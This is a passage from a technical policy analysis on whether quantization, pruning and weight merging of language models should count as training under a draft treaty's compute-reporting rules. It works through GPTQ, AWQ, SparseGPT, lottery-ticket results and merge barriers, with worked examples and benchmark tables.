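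Quantized models usually have no descendants, probably because a developer who wants to train a model further would normally start from the full-precision weights. Laufer and colleagues trace the family of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, which has 147 members across five generations. The base model has 18 children (13 quantizations and five fine-tunes), and all the later generations descend from two of the fine-tunes. In the larger network of Wei and colleagues, fewer than 5% of derivatives have children of their own. Because quantized models have so few descendants, an error in classifying one rarely spreads to others.

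Merged models are harder to trace. In Wei and colleagues' network, the average merged model has about three parents, assuming each of the other derivatives has one. Anyone applying the Commission's rule on cumulative compute would have to work out the training history of all three parents and their ancestors, and one undeclared link would make the total wrong. Merges also connect model families. The largest connected group in the network contains 299,490 models, including descendants of Qwen and of two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. Models with a single parent cannot connect separate family trees, so the small number with several parents must connect them.

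### What a reporting duty would involve

If a regulator adopted the any-change reading and required a filing for each published conversion, it would receive about 300 filings a day, or 110,000 a year, based on Delangue's figure of 9,200 new GGUF models a month. Most would be for slightly less accurate copies of existing models. Merges would add perhaps 14 filings a day if their share of new uploads has stayed the same since February. With 30 days to respond, as in the draft treaty, the regulator would have about 9,000 conversions in its queue at any time. If each took an hour to check, it would need nearly 40 people working every day of the year.

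The number would be higher if the duty applied to each set of weights, because one repository can hold many. A GGUF repository listed on Hugging Face for FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, offers at least eleven versions of the model, from 16 bits per weight down to about two. If ten versions were typical, 300 repositories a day would mean 3,000 filings a day. None of these figures include conversions that companies and private users make but never publish.

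Most of those filing would have little to report, because the draft treaty asks for the training code and access to the data, and someone who rounds a Qwen model's weights at home has neither. Users with no organization behind them account for 39% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' 2025 figures, so many of the filers would be private individuals. Others would be large companies. Under a literal test, the register would list the chipmaker AMD as having trained many very large models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the summer report, AMD uploaded many converted versions of such models in the first seven months of 2026 but released no original model with more than 100 billion parameters.

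A regulator could cut the workload by exempting models with few downloads, and a limit of 200 downloads would exempt six in seven models. But nobody knows when they create a model how popular it will be, and a dangerous model could cause harm with very few downloads.

A compute threshold works much better for conversions. Running 250,000 tokens of calibration text through even the largest open model released in the first seven months of 2026, which has 2.78 trillion parameters, would take about 7,000 times less compute than the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. Very few fine-tunes would need a report either. A developer fine-tuning a model with a billion parameters would need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads. The remaining reports would come mainly from organizations that train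 substantial models themselves. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts the number of mainline open language models, on which the rest of the ecosystem builds, at about 1,500, which is fewer than one in a thousand of the records on the Hub.

These results hold only if the threshold applies to the compute used for the change itself. If it applied to cumulative compute, including the parent's training, it would filter out far fewer models. A model with 7 billion parameters passes 10²² FLOP after about 240 billion tokens, and developers now commonly train models of that size on trillions of tokens. Every quantized copy or merge of such a model would start above the threshold. A rule that counts the parents' compute to catch merges therefore needs another way to exempt the 300 conversions a day.

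## GPTQ and calibration-based quantization

Quantization methods range from rounding each weight to the nearest value on a grid, which uses no data, to training the model further. Calibrated quantization lies in between. A rule that exempts compression but covers training has to specify where in this range training begins.

### Plain rounding

With b bits, a weight can take one of 2^b values. A common scheme spaces these values evenly between the smallest and the largest weight, so the distance between neighbouring values is

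step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

The toy model's four weights, (0.8, 0.1, 1.4, −0.3), span a range of 1.7. Four bits divide that range into 15 steps of about 0.113, and two bits divide it into three steps of about 0.567. Rounding to the nearest grid value moves a weight by at most half a step, so the largest possible error is about 0.057 at four bits and 0.283 at two. Removing one bit roughly doubles the largest possible error. The average error is about a quarter of a step, because weights fall more or less at random between grid values.

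One unusually large weight widens the grid's steps for every weight that shares the grid. Developers therefore often give each group of 32 or 128 weights its own step size, which takes slightly more storage. They may also use a narrower grid and clip extreme weights, setting each to the nearest end of the grid. Clipping can change a weight by more than half a step.

An inspector who has the parent model can easily verify plain rounding by repeating it with the same settings and comparing the result with the developer's file. If an unclipped weight lies more than half a step from its original value, the developer did something other than round to the nearest value.

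### How GPTQ works

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced the best-known method that rounds with the help of data. A language model consists mostly of linear layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, W. Let X stand for the inputs that reach a layer when calibration text runs through the model. GPTQ looks for a table of rounded weights, Ŵ, that makes

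‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. This is the squared difference between the layer's original outputs and its outputs after rounding, added up over the calibration text. Plain rounding keeps each weight close to its old value, while GPTQ tries to keep the outputs close and lets individual weights move further if that helps.

Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from a collection of web pages, about 262,000 tokens in all. For each layer, the software uses the inputs to compute a matrix

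H = 2XXᵀ

which records how large each input tends to be and how closely each pair of inputs varies together. It then works through W one column at a time, where a column holds all the weights that multiply one particular input. After rounding a column, it shifts the columns it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. If q is the weight just rounded and j is a later weight in the same row, the formula is

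shift of weight j = −(w_q − rounded w_q) × [H⁻¹]_jq / [H⁻¹]_qq

The formula comes from an older method for pruning networks. The software adds a small constant to the diagonal of H to keep the arithmetic stable.

For example, suppose two weights are both 0.4, the grid consists of whole numbers, and the calibration text provides two nearly identical inputs, (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The original output is 0.76 for both inputs. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0, so the output falls to 0.

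GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, which leaves an error of 0.4. XXᵀ has 1.81 on its diagonal and 1.8 elsewhere, so the formula raises the second weight by 0.4 × 1.8 / 1.81, or about 0.398. This brings it to 0.798, which rounds to 1. With weights of 0 and 1, the outputs are 0.9 and 1.0. The total squared error is 0.077, about one-fifteenth of the 1.155 from plain rounding.

The second weight ended up 0.6 from where it started, further than rounding to the nearest value could have moved it. The calibration data caused this. If the two inputs had been unrelated in that data, the shift would have been zero and both weights would have become 0. The same original model can therefore produce different quantized models depending on the calibration data, without any gradient steps.

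GPTQ can preserve a model's accuracy much better than plain rounding. Frantar and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on OPT-175B, Meta's open model with 175 billion parameters. The original scored 8.34. At 4 bits, GPTQ scored 8.37 and plain rounding 10.54. At 3 bits, GPTQ scored 8.68, while plain rounding scored about 7,300 and left the model unusable. These tests used one grid for each row of weights. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, found a much smaller gap when they rounded Llama 2 70B to 3 bits with a separate grid for each group of 128 weights. Plain rounding scored 3.98 and GPTQ 3.88, against 3.32 for the original.

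Quantizing OPT-175B took 4.2 hours on one A100 chip. Even at the chip's peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total would be under 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

### An equivalent algorithm from 1986

GPTQ was first presented as a series of algebraic updates, and it was unclear why rounding one column at a time worked so well for a whole layer. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (Chen, Shabanzadeh et al., 2025) explained this by proving that GPTQ is equivalent to a classical algorithm from the mathematics of lattices.

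In the two-weight example, every choice of whole-number weights gives a pair of outputs. For example, weights of (1, 0) give (1, 0.9), and weights of (0, 1) give (0.9, 1). When plotted, these pairs form a regular slanted pattern of points called a lattice. The original outputs, (0.76, 0.76), lie between the points, and the best rounding gives the lattice point closest to them. Finding that point is the closest vector problem, which is so hard in many dimensions that practical methods only approximate the answer.

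László Babai published one such method in 1986. It divides the lattice into parallel planes, moves the target onto the nearest plane, and repeats this within that plane until only one point remains. In the example, the planes are lines, and the method finds one of the two closest points. Chen and colleagues proved that GPTQ makes the same choices as Babai's algorithm if GPTQ processes the columns in reverse order and Babai's algorithm skips its usual preparatory step. Birnick gave a shorter proof soon afterwards in *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (2025).

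The equivalence also gives GPTQ a guarantee. Its squared output error cannot exceed

¼ × Σ (step² × d)

where the sum runs over the weights in a row. For each weight, d measures how much of its input the inputs still to be processed cannot reproduce. In the example, d is about 0.02 for the first weight and 1.81 for the second, so the limit is 0.457. The worst case for plain rounding with the same inputs is 1.805. The guarantee covers one layer at a time, and only on the calibration text. It also assumes that no weight is clipped, which the original GPTQ does not ensure. Chen and colleagues designed versions that avoid clipping, and they point out that the newest 4-bit floating-point formats use such small groups that clipping hardly arises.

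This result is awkward for a legal definition because it supports two conflicting views. Babai's algorithm has nothing to do with neural networks and stops after a single pass, which supports the common view that GPTQ isn't training. But the closest vector problem is an optimization problem, so the proof also strengthens the literal reading of the draft treaty, under which calibrated quantization is a training run.

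### From rounding to training

Other methods rely on data less or more than GPTQ does. AWQ, from Lin and colleagues, is based on the observation that weights matter more when they multiply large inputs. Before rounding, it multiplies those weights by a factor and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This scaling alone doesn't change the layer's output, but it reduces the effect of rounding on the important weights. In one test at 3 bits, doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels (sets of weights that share an input) cut a model's perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92.

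AWQ chooses the factors by trying 20 settings for each layer and keeping the one that brings the layer's outputs on the calibration text closest to the original outputs. This is a search in the same sense as trying fifty mixtures of two models and keeping the best. Apart from this, AWQ uses the calibration text only to measure the average size of each input.

AutoRound, described in *Optimize Weight Rounding via Signed Gradient Descent for the Quantization of LLMs* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), does use gradient steps. It adds an adjustable offset to each weight just before rounding. Over 200 steps, it adjusts the offsets to bring the outputs of a block of layers closer to the original outputs, using only the sign of each gradient. The size of each change starts at 0.005 and falls linearly to zero, so an offset can move by at most 200 × 0.005 / 2 = 0.5 of a grid step. With the default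 settings, quantizing a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual estimate.

In quantization-aware training, the software temporarily rounds the weights each time it runs the model during fine-tuning, so the errors it measures include those caused by rounding. It then updates a full-precision copy of the weights, using an approximate gradient because rounding has no useful gradient. When training ends, the developer rounds that copy permanently.

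| Method | Use of data | Gradient steps | Furthest a weight can move, apart from clipping | What the method tries to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | None | No | Half a step | The parent's weights |
| AWQ | Average input sizes and a search over 20 settings | No | Half a step on a rescaled grid | The parent's layer outputs |
| GPTQ | How inputs vary together | No | No fixed limit | The parent's layer outputs |
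| AutoRound | 200 rounds of adjustment | Yes | One step | The parent's outputs, block by block |
| Quantization-aware training | A fine-tuning dataset | Yes | No fixed limit | Usually the correct answers in the data |

A test based on gradient steps would count AutoRound as training but not GPTQ, which is odd because GPTQ can move a weight further. AutoRound keeps every weight within one quantization step of its original value. In the two-weight example, if the second input had always been about a fifth as large as the first, GPTQ would have raised the second weight from 0.4 to about 2.4.

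### Whether calibration is learning

There is good evidence that calibration fits a model to data. Lin and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize a 6.7-billion-parameter model to 3 bits twice, calibrating once on medical abstracts from PubMed and once on emails from the company Enron. Each version had a lower (better) perplexity on the kind of text used to calibrate it. On the emails, the email-calibrated version had a perplexity of 45.52 and the abstract-calibrated version 50.41. On the abstracts, the figures were 34.81 and 32.48 respectively. Learning procedures typically do better on familiar data than on unfamiliar data. With AWQ the differences were only 0.5 to 0.6, as expected of a method that takes so little from the text.

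The choice of calibration text can matter even more for models that reason at length before answering. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) rounded the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ. Its average accuracy was 28% when they calibrated on Wikipedia text and 65% when they calibrated on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Under the capability reading, someone who compared only these two files might conclude that the second had undergone training.

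But the full-precision parent scored 73%, and it had written the worked solutions itself. The better calibration text preserved more of an existing ability and added nothing new. This follows from GPTQ's objective, which uses the parent's outputs as the target, whereas ordinary training uses the next token in the text. If a calibration passage states a fact that the parent gets wrong, GPTQ still optimizes for the parent's mistaken response.

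The second argument is the stronger one for a rule on training. It suggests a workable test, which is whether the unmodified parent already has the best possible score on the objective. For GPTQ, AWQ and AutoRound it does, because the objective measures how far the quantized model's outputs differ from the parent's, and a perfect result would be an exact functional copy. A model about to be fine-tuned does not have a perfect score, or there would be no reason to fine-tune it. This test groups AutoRound with the other compression methods even though it uses gradients, and quantization-aware training on correct answers with fine-tuning.

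The distinction depends on knowing which model supplied the target. A developer could secretly fine-tune a model, run GPTQ on the result, and describe the file as a quantized copy of the original. The software and logs would be the same as if the developer had quantized the original, except for the identity of the parent model. A quantized model that matches its parent's outputs on sample text may also behave differently on other inputs, and rounding can restore knowledge that a developer had trained the model to forget.

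### The same format with and without training

Several recent open models have no public full-precision version for an inspector to compare with. For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking with most of its weights stored as 4-bit integers. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Moonshot fine-tuned the model using quantization-aware training, which simulated low-precision arithmetic but kept full-precision weights during the process. The released file is 594 gigabytes, while the earlier Kimi K2 was 1.03 terabytes, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

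In *Qwen3.6 35B A3B INT4 RTN*, the Hugging Face user casperhansen later put a different model into the same format by plain rounding. The format applies only to the model's experts, the parts of the network that each process only some of the tokens, and stores their weights as 4-bit integers in groups of 32. The conversion cut the file from 72 to 23 gigabytes and used no data. The page states that Moonshot made its weights with quantization-aware training and that this file has had none, a difference that would not be visible from the format itself.

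A rule that exempted all 4-bit files would therefore exempt some fine-tuned models, while a rule that treated them all as newly trained would include models that had only been rounded. The Qwen conversion is easy to check because its parent model is public and the page includes the short program that made it. An inspector would need Moonshot's full-precision weights to check Kimi K2 Thinking the same way. Even then, the last operation would look like ordinary rounding, because the training came before it.

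OpenAI's gpt-oss models raise the same problem in another format. OpenAI released them in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which 32 weights share a scale. NVIDIA describes a method that expands the weights to 16 bits, fine-tunes the expanded model, and then uses quantization-aware training to return it to 4 bits. Under the any-change reading, all three stages could count as training, even the expansion to 16 bits. Companies other than the developer can also produce MXFP4 versions of a model. Wafer AI, for instance, made *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* by converting a later Kimi model that Moonshot had released in its own 4-bit format.

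### How much accuracy remains

Recent tests consistently show that 8-bit quantization barely reduces accuracy. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. With the best 8-bit method, average accuracy fell by less than one point, even though they rounded both the weights and the numbers that pass between layers. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits usually lowers accuracy by a point or two, but losses at 3 bits vary widely.

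| Model | Test | Source | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Five reasoning benchmarks | Liu and colleagues | 48.7% | 47.4% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Five reasoning benchmarks | Liu and colleagues | 74.5% | 73.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Six reasoning benchmarks | Lian and colleagues | 72.5% | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tool use over several turns | Lian and colleagues | 52.1% | 50.9% | 31.4% |
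| Qwen3-30B | Six reasoning benchmarks | Lian and colleagues | 74.8% | 74.6% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | Tool use over several turns | Lian and colleagues | 55.9% | 54.1% | 47.3% |

Liu and colleagues' figures are for whichever of AWQ and GPTQ did better, and Lian and colleagues' are for GPTQ. Larger models usually lose less accuracy. The loss also depends on how the model was trained. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 3-bit rounding lowered the score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning by 15 points, compared with 10 points for a model of the same size trained on another model's answers.

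The choice of quantization method matters much more at 2 bits than at 4. Cheng and colleagues measured the average accuracy of Mistral-7B, an older open model, on 11 tasks that don't require long reasoning. The unquantized model scored 63.3%. At 4 bits, it scored between 62% and 63% with plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ and AutoRound. At 2 bits, it scored about 30% with plain rounding and AWQ, 39.6% with GPTQ and 52.7% with AutoRound.

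These measurements show that the capability reading would be hard to apply. At 3 bits, Qwen3-30B lost nothing on the reasoning benchmarks but more than eight points on tool use, so an inspector's finding would depend on the choice of test. A 4-bit version of the same model, made without calibration data, beat its parent by 2.5 points on the reasoning benchmarks. A regulator who took that gain at face value would have to conclude that rounding had added capability, but it is probably due to chance, because Lian and colleagues used at most 100 questions per benchmark.

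A quantized model may also need more computation to reach the same accuracy. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B wrote 12% more reasoning text after 4-bit GPTQ and 49% more after 3-bit GPTQ. Earlier, Liu and colleagues found little change in length at 4 bits but longer answers under more aggressive rounding. In one of Lian and colleagues' tests, the extra text cancelled the speed gained from smaller weights, and the 4-bit model took 292 seconds, compared with 285 for the original.

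Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without changing the weights. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, used AWQ to round a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits, and its score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. In 139 of its 265 failures, the model had reached the right answer partway through its reasoning and then abandoned it. Lotfi and colleagues then made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely during inference, which cut errors of this kind by up to 58% and improved accuracy. An inspector who treated 47% as the 3-bit model's limit would have underestimated it.

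## Pruning, from compression to networks found by deletion

Developers prune a model by setting some of its weights to zero, so that it takes less memory or runs faster. The share of weights that are zero is the model's sparsity. Like rounding, pruning normally reduces accuracy somewhat. The choice of which weights to delete can also add abilities, though most people think of pruning as compression.

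### Three ways to choose

The simplest rule deletes the smallest weights. It needs no data, but it goes wrong when a small weight multiplies a large input.

In 1992, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, proposed estimating the damage instead. Once training has reached a minimum of the error, moving any weight makes the error rise, and the curvature of the error shows how fast. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, records the curvature for every pair of weights in a matrix H. It estimates the extra error from deleting weight q as

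damage = w_q² / (2 × [H⁻¹]_qq)

The method deletes the weight with the lowest estimate, then adjusts all the others to compensate, using a formula instead of gradient steps. GPTQ later used this formula to compensate for rounding errors.

Hassibi and Stork tried Optimal Brain Surgeon on a network of nine weights that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Pruning by size deleted a weight the network needed, and so did pruning by an earlier damage estimate that ignored interactions between weights. Further training could not repair either network. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, and the adjusted network made no errors. On three larger benchmark problems, it removed 62% to 90% of the weights without reducing accuracy.

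For a model with 175 billion weights, H would have about 3 × 10²² entries. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) made the idea practical by treating each layer separately. It uses the same objective and column-by-column compensation as GPTQ, but deletes weights instead of rounding them.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, simplified this further. Their method, Wanda, gives each weight the score

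score = |weight| × size of its input over the calibration text

and deletes the lowest scores in each row. It is what remains of SparseGPT's criterion if one ignores how the inputs vary together. Wanda doesn't adjust the surviving weights at all.

The four-weight model shows how these criteria can disagree. Suppose its inputs vary around zero in the calibration text. The second input is typically about 5 in size and the others about 1. The first and third inputs nearly always move together, with a correlation of 0.99, and no other pair is correlated.

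| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Typical size of input | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Wanda's score | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Typical output error after deletion and compensation | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

Pruning by size deletes the second weight, which typically changes the output by 0.5. Wanda deletes the fourth, for a change of 0.3. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the first, even though it is the second largest, because it can compensate by raising the third weight from 1.4 to about 2.19. The output then typically changes by only 0.11.

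### How much a model can lose

Frantar and Alistarh used SparseGPT to delete half the weights of OPT-175B in about four hours on one chip. The model's perplexity went from 8.35 to 8.21, a slight improvement that they think is specific to the test text. Deleting the smallest half of the weights instead raised it to about 43,000. SparseGPT harmed smaller models more, raising the perplexity of a version with 1.3 billion parameters from 14.62 to 17.46. The method can also round the remaining weights while pruning. OPT-175B with half its weights deleted and the rest at 4 bits had a perplexity of 8.29, better than the 8.68 of a 3-bit GPTQ version that takes the same memory.

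Scattered zeros do little to speed up a model on most chips. Many chips can run faster with the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero, but this pattern restricts which weights can be deleted, so the model loses more accuracy. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) tested the pattern on recent reasoning models, pruning only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. The table compares the average scores from *SpenseGPT* with earlier ones from Sun and colleagues.

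| Model | Weights deleted | Tested by | Unpruned | By size | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Half | Sun and colleagues | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Half | Sun and colleagues | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Two of every four | Sun and colleagues | 67.1% | 60.0% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Two of every four | Lee and colleagues | 71.7% | – | 19.0% | 60.3% |
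| Seed-OSS-36B | Two of every four | Lee and colleagues | 73.9% | – | 9.9% | 65.2% |

In 2023, Wanda looked as good as SparseGPT. On the newer models, Wanda fails almost completely, probably because the 2026 tests include competition mathematics and programming, where one mistake can spoil a long answer. Lee and colleagues got much better results by leaving part of each layer unpruned. Qwen3-32B averaged 70.8% with a quarter of its feed-forward weights deleted. SparseGPT is still the starting point for new methods of this kind, including *ROSE* (2026), which prunes the columns in a different order.

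Other developers take models that are divided into experts and delete whole experts. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by how much it typically adds to its layer's output when the model uses it, and delete the lowest scorers. They removed half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, and the models lost at most 2% of their accuracy at writing code.

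This does not seem to hold for all tasks. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) used the same method on Qwen3-30B and tested the pruned model on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger. With half the experts removed, the model kept 99% of its score on classifying and extracting information but only 70% on writing marketing text and email templates. With a quarter removed, it kept 94% on the writing tasks.

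One of their scores, for finding the brand name in a customer's description, rose by about four points whether the model lost a quarter or half of its experts. Every description in the test contained a brand name, but the original model had too often answered that there was none. A pruned model would score higher if it were merely more likely to name a brand. Under the capability reading, an inspector who relied on this test could mistake such a change in tendency for a new ability.

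### Retraining after pruning

At very high sparsity, pruning without retraining stops working. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compares two ways of deleting 95% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights. SparseGPT, which does no retraining, took a quarter of an hour and left the model with a perplexity of 5,619. A method that deleted weights gradually while training on 524 million tokens reached 13.48. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) cites a comparison in which, for a fixed retraining budget, pruning in one step worked better below about 80% sparsity and repeated pruning and retraining worked better above it.

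Companies that prune models for release often retrain them afterward, which is ordinary training with gradient steps. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that NVIDIA cut a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion parameters, then trained the smaller model on 63 billion tokens to imitate the larger one. By the usual estimate, this training took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.5 × 10²² including the larger model's forward passes. Under the draft treaty, NVIDIA would have to report the retraining, but the deletion alone would fall far below the threshold.

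Mistral, a French AI company, alternates between pruning and distillation. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes using this "prune-distill-repeat" process to shrink an existing model into several smaller ones, and calls the process pre-training. Under the draft treaty, a developer could use that label to claim the higher limit for pre-training, unless the treaty treated pruned models, like merged ones, as no newer than the models they were made from.

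Even heavy retraining doesn't always restore what pruning removed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a public Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then retrained on about 94 billion tokens. The model kept only 49% of the original's score on school mathematics problems and 34% on a programming test.

### Subnetworks of untrained networks

Wanda does not change the weights it keeps, and an inspector can confirm this by comparing the pruned model's file with the parent's. Two experiments on small image classifiers show that such a match does not prove that nobody trained the pruned model.

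In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, and reset the rest to their random starting values. The remaining network trained well, a finding known as the lottery ticket hypothesis. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) tested such networks without retraining them. A network of random weights recognizes about 10% of handwritten digits, which is chance. After deletion, one of these networks recognized nearly 40%, with all its remaining weights still at their random values. Keeping weights that were large after training and had not changed sign raised this to about 80%.

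Only a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to delete, passed from the trained network to the random one. Zhou and colleagues explain the result by arguing that "masking is training". The deleted weights had mostly been shrinking during training, so setting them to zero moved them in the same direction as training had.

They then optimized the mask itself and reached 95.3% on the digits, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On small colour photographs, their deepest network scored 65.3% with an optimized mask and 78.3% with trained weights. They also pointed out that a developer could store such a network as a mask and the single random seed that generates its weights.

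Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled this up to ImageNet, a standard test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They gave each random weight a separate score. At every step, the network ran with only the top-scoring 30% of weights in each layer. Backpropagation then found how the error would change if each connection contributed more, and the software adjusted the scores:

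new score = old score − step size × gradient at the receiving unit × input × weight

The method never changed the weights, only their scores. It also updated the scores of deleted weights, so a weight could return if its score rose enough. Choosing the top 30% has no useful gradient, so the method used an approximation, much as quantization-aware training does for rounding.

In one experiment, deleting weights from a random Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights, left a subnetwork of 20.6 million that classified 73.3% of the test images correctly. ResNet-34, a conventionally trained network with 21.8 million weights, got the same score. Training the full Wide ResNet-50 normally works better than deletion, reaching 78.1%. The subnetwork's score also depended on the kind of random weights. It was 73.3% when all the weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in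 sign, and 68.0% when they were drawn from a bell curve.

This was a full optimization run, with 100 passes through the training images, and it turned a useless model into a useful one. Rules could still miss it, because if the developer stored the mask separately, the hash of the weight file would never change, just as with an adapter. The draft treaty covers processes that optimize "an AI's parameters", and a developer might object that the scores were never parameters of the AI. The better view is that the zeros are parameter values and the search chose them. A developer could raise the same objection to the European Commission's wording about compute that contributes to parameter updates, but not to its cumulative count, which includes whatever contributed to a model's capabilities.

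### Why a large random network contains a good one

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave these results a theoretical basis in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They proved that, for any target network whose weights are not too large and any chosen precision, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide will almost certainly contain a subnetwork that matches the target's output to that precision for every input in the allowed range. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and the precision, and the subnetwork has at most a constant multiple of the target's number of weights.

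The proof builds the target one weight at a time. A path through two random weights can imitate a weight of 0.6 if their product is close to 0.6, as with 0.75 × 0.8. Pruning keeps that path and deletes the alternatives. If one path in a thousand is close enough, 5,000 paths will contain a match more than 99% of the time. The full construction uses two such paths for each weight, one for positive inputs and one for negative, because the units in these networks pass on only positive signals. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the theorem to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

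The theorem shows that a good subnetwork exists but doesn't provide a quick way to find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork in every case. Ordinary training has the same theoretical limitation but still works in practice. A more practical obstacle is that the random network has to be much larger than the target. A developer with a lot of compute would do better to train the weights, so pruning a random network is an unlikely way to build a secret frontier model.

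### What a mask can carry

Deleting weights from a model that already works is a more realistic concern. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models until they stopped improving, froze the weights, and used the same data to learn a mask that deletes some of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mask raised the score on an instruction-following test from 59.6% to 65.6%, while further ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 57.5%. Deleting weights at random gave 58.8%, so the gain came from the choice of weights. On five other tests, the mask added between 0.5 and 2.5 points. These gains are mostly small, but someone who compared the files would see only a pruned model.

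The number of possible masks limits how much information deletion can add. There are roughly 2ⁿ ways to delete half of n weights, so the choice can carry almost n bits. For a model with 30 billion weights, that is nearly 4 gigabytes. Choosing which half of the 128 experts to delete in each of Qwen3-30B's 48 expert layers carries about 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. That is too little to hold much learned from data, although it could be enough to switch off an existing behaviour. Malach and colleagues also found, in theory, that deleting whole units from a random two-layer network is no more powerful than training the last layer alone, and much weaker than deleting individual weights. A rule could therefore restrict removing large parts of a model less than deleting scattered individual weights.

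For scattered deletions, how the weights were chosen matters more than the fact that they were deleted. As with GPTQ and fine-tuning, the test is whether the unmodified parent already has the best possible score on the objective. SparseGPT's objective is to reproduce the parent's outputs, which the parent does perfectly, and Wanda is a simpler method with the same goal, so neither counts as training. Zhang and colleagues chose masks to produce correct answers on a dataset, and Ramanujan and colleagues started from a network that could do nothing, so both methods count as training.

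An inspector needs more than the weights to apply this test, but a developer who used Wanda can supply the parent model, the calibration text and the sparsity setting. If the inspector repeats the calculation with these, it should give the same mask, apart from a few weights with nearly equal scores. A mask learned from other data would differ in far more places.

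## Weight averaging and task arithmetic

An inspector can check most merges even more easily than a pruned model. Simple merging methods use no data, so the inspector needs only the parents' weights and the proportions to repeat the calculation. Predicting what the merged model can do is harder. Averaging two arbitrary networks usually produces one that doesn't work at all, but if the two have a common ancestor, the result is often better than either.

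### Why a common ancestor matters

Suppose a network has two units, each of which multiplies the input x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. With weights (1, −1), the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so the network computes the absolute value of x. With weights (−1, 1), the units swap roles but the network computes the same function. The average of the two networks has weights (0, 0) and outputs 0 for every input.

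The trouble builds up along the straight path between the two networks. A mixture that takes a share α of its weights from the second network outputs |1 − 2α| times the correct answer, which is half of it a quarter of the way along and nothing at the midpoint. Researchers measure this as a loss barrier:

barrier = highest error on the path − error of the worse parent

In networks that start from different random weights, units in the same position need not do the same job. Even a layer of ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways that compute the same function. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the units of one network to match another before averaging. This removed the barrier between two independently trained image classifiers, although they also found a case where reordering was not enough.

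Averaging can also fail when two networks start from the same random weights. In an experiment by Jonathan Frankle and others, described in *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), two networks began with identical weights and trained on ImageNet with the same settings, but saw the images in a different order. Averaging their weights produced a network that did no better than random guessing. When the two networks shared the first part of their training and then separated, averaging did not reduce accuracy.

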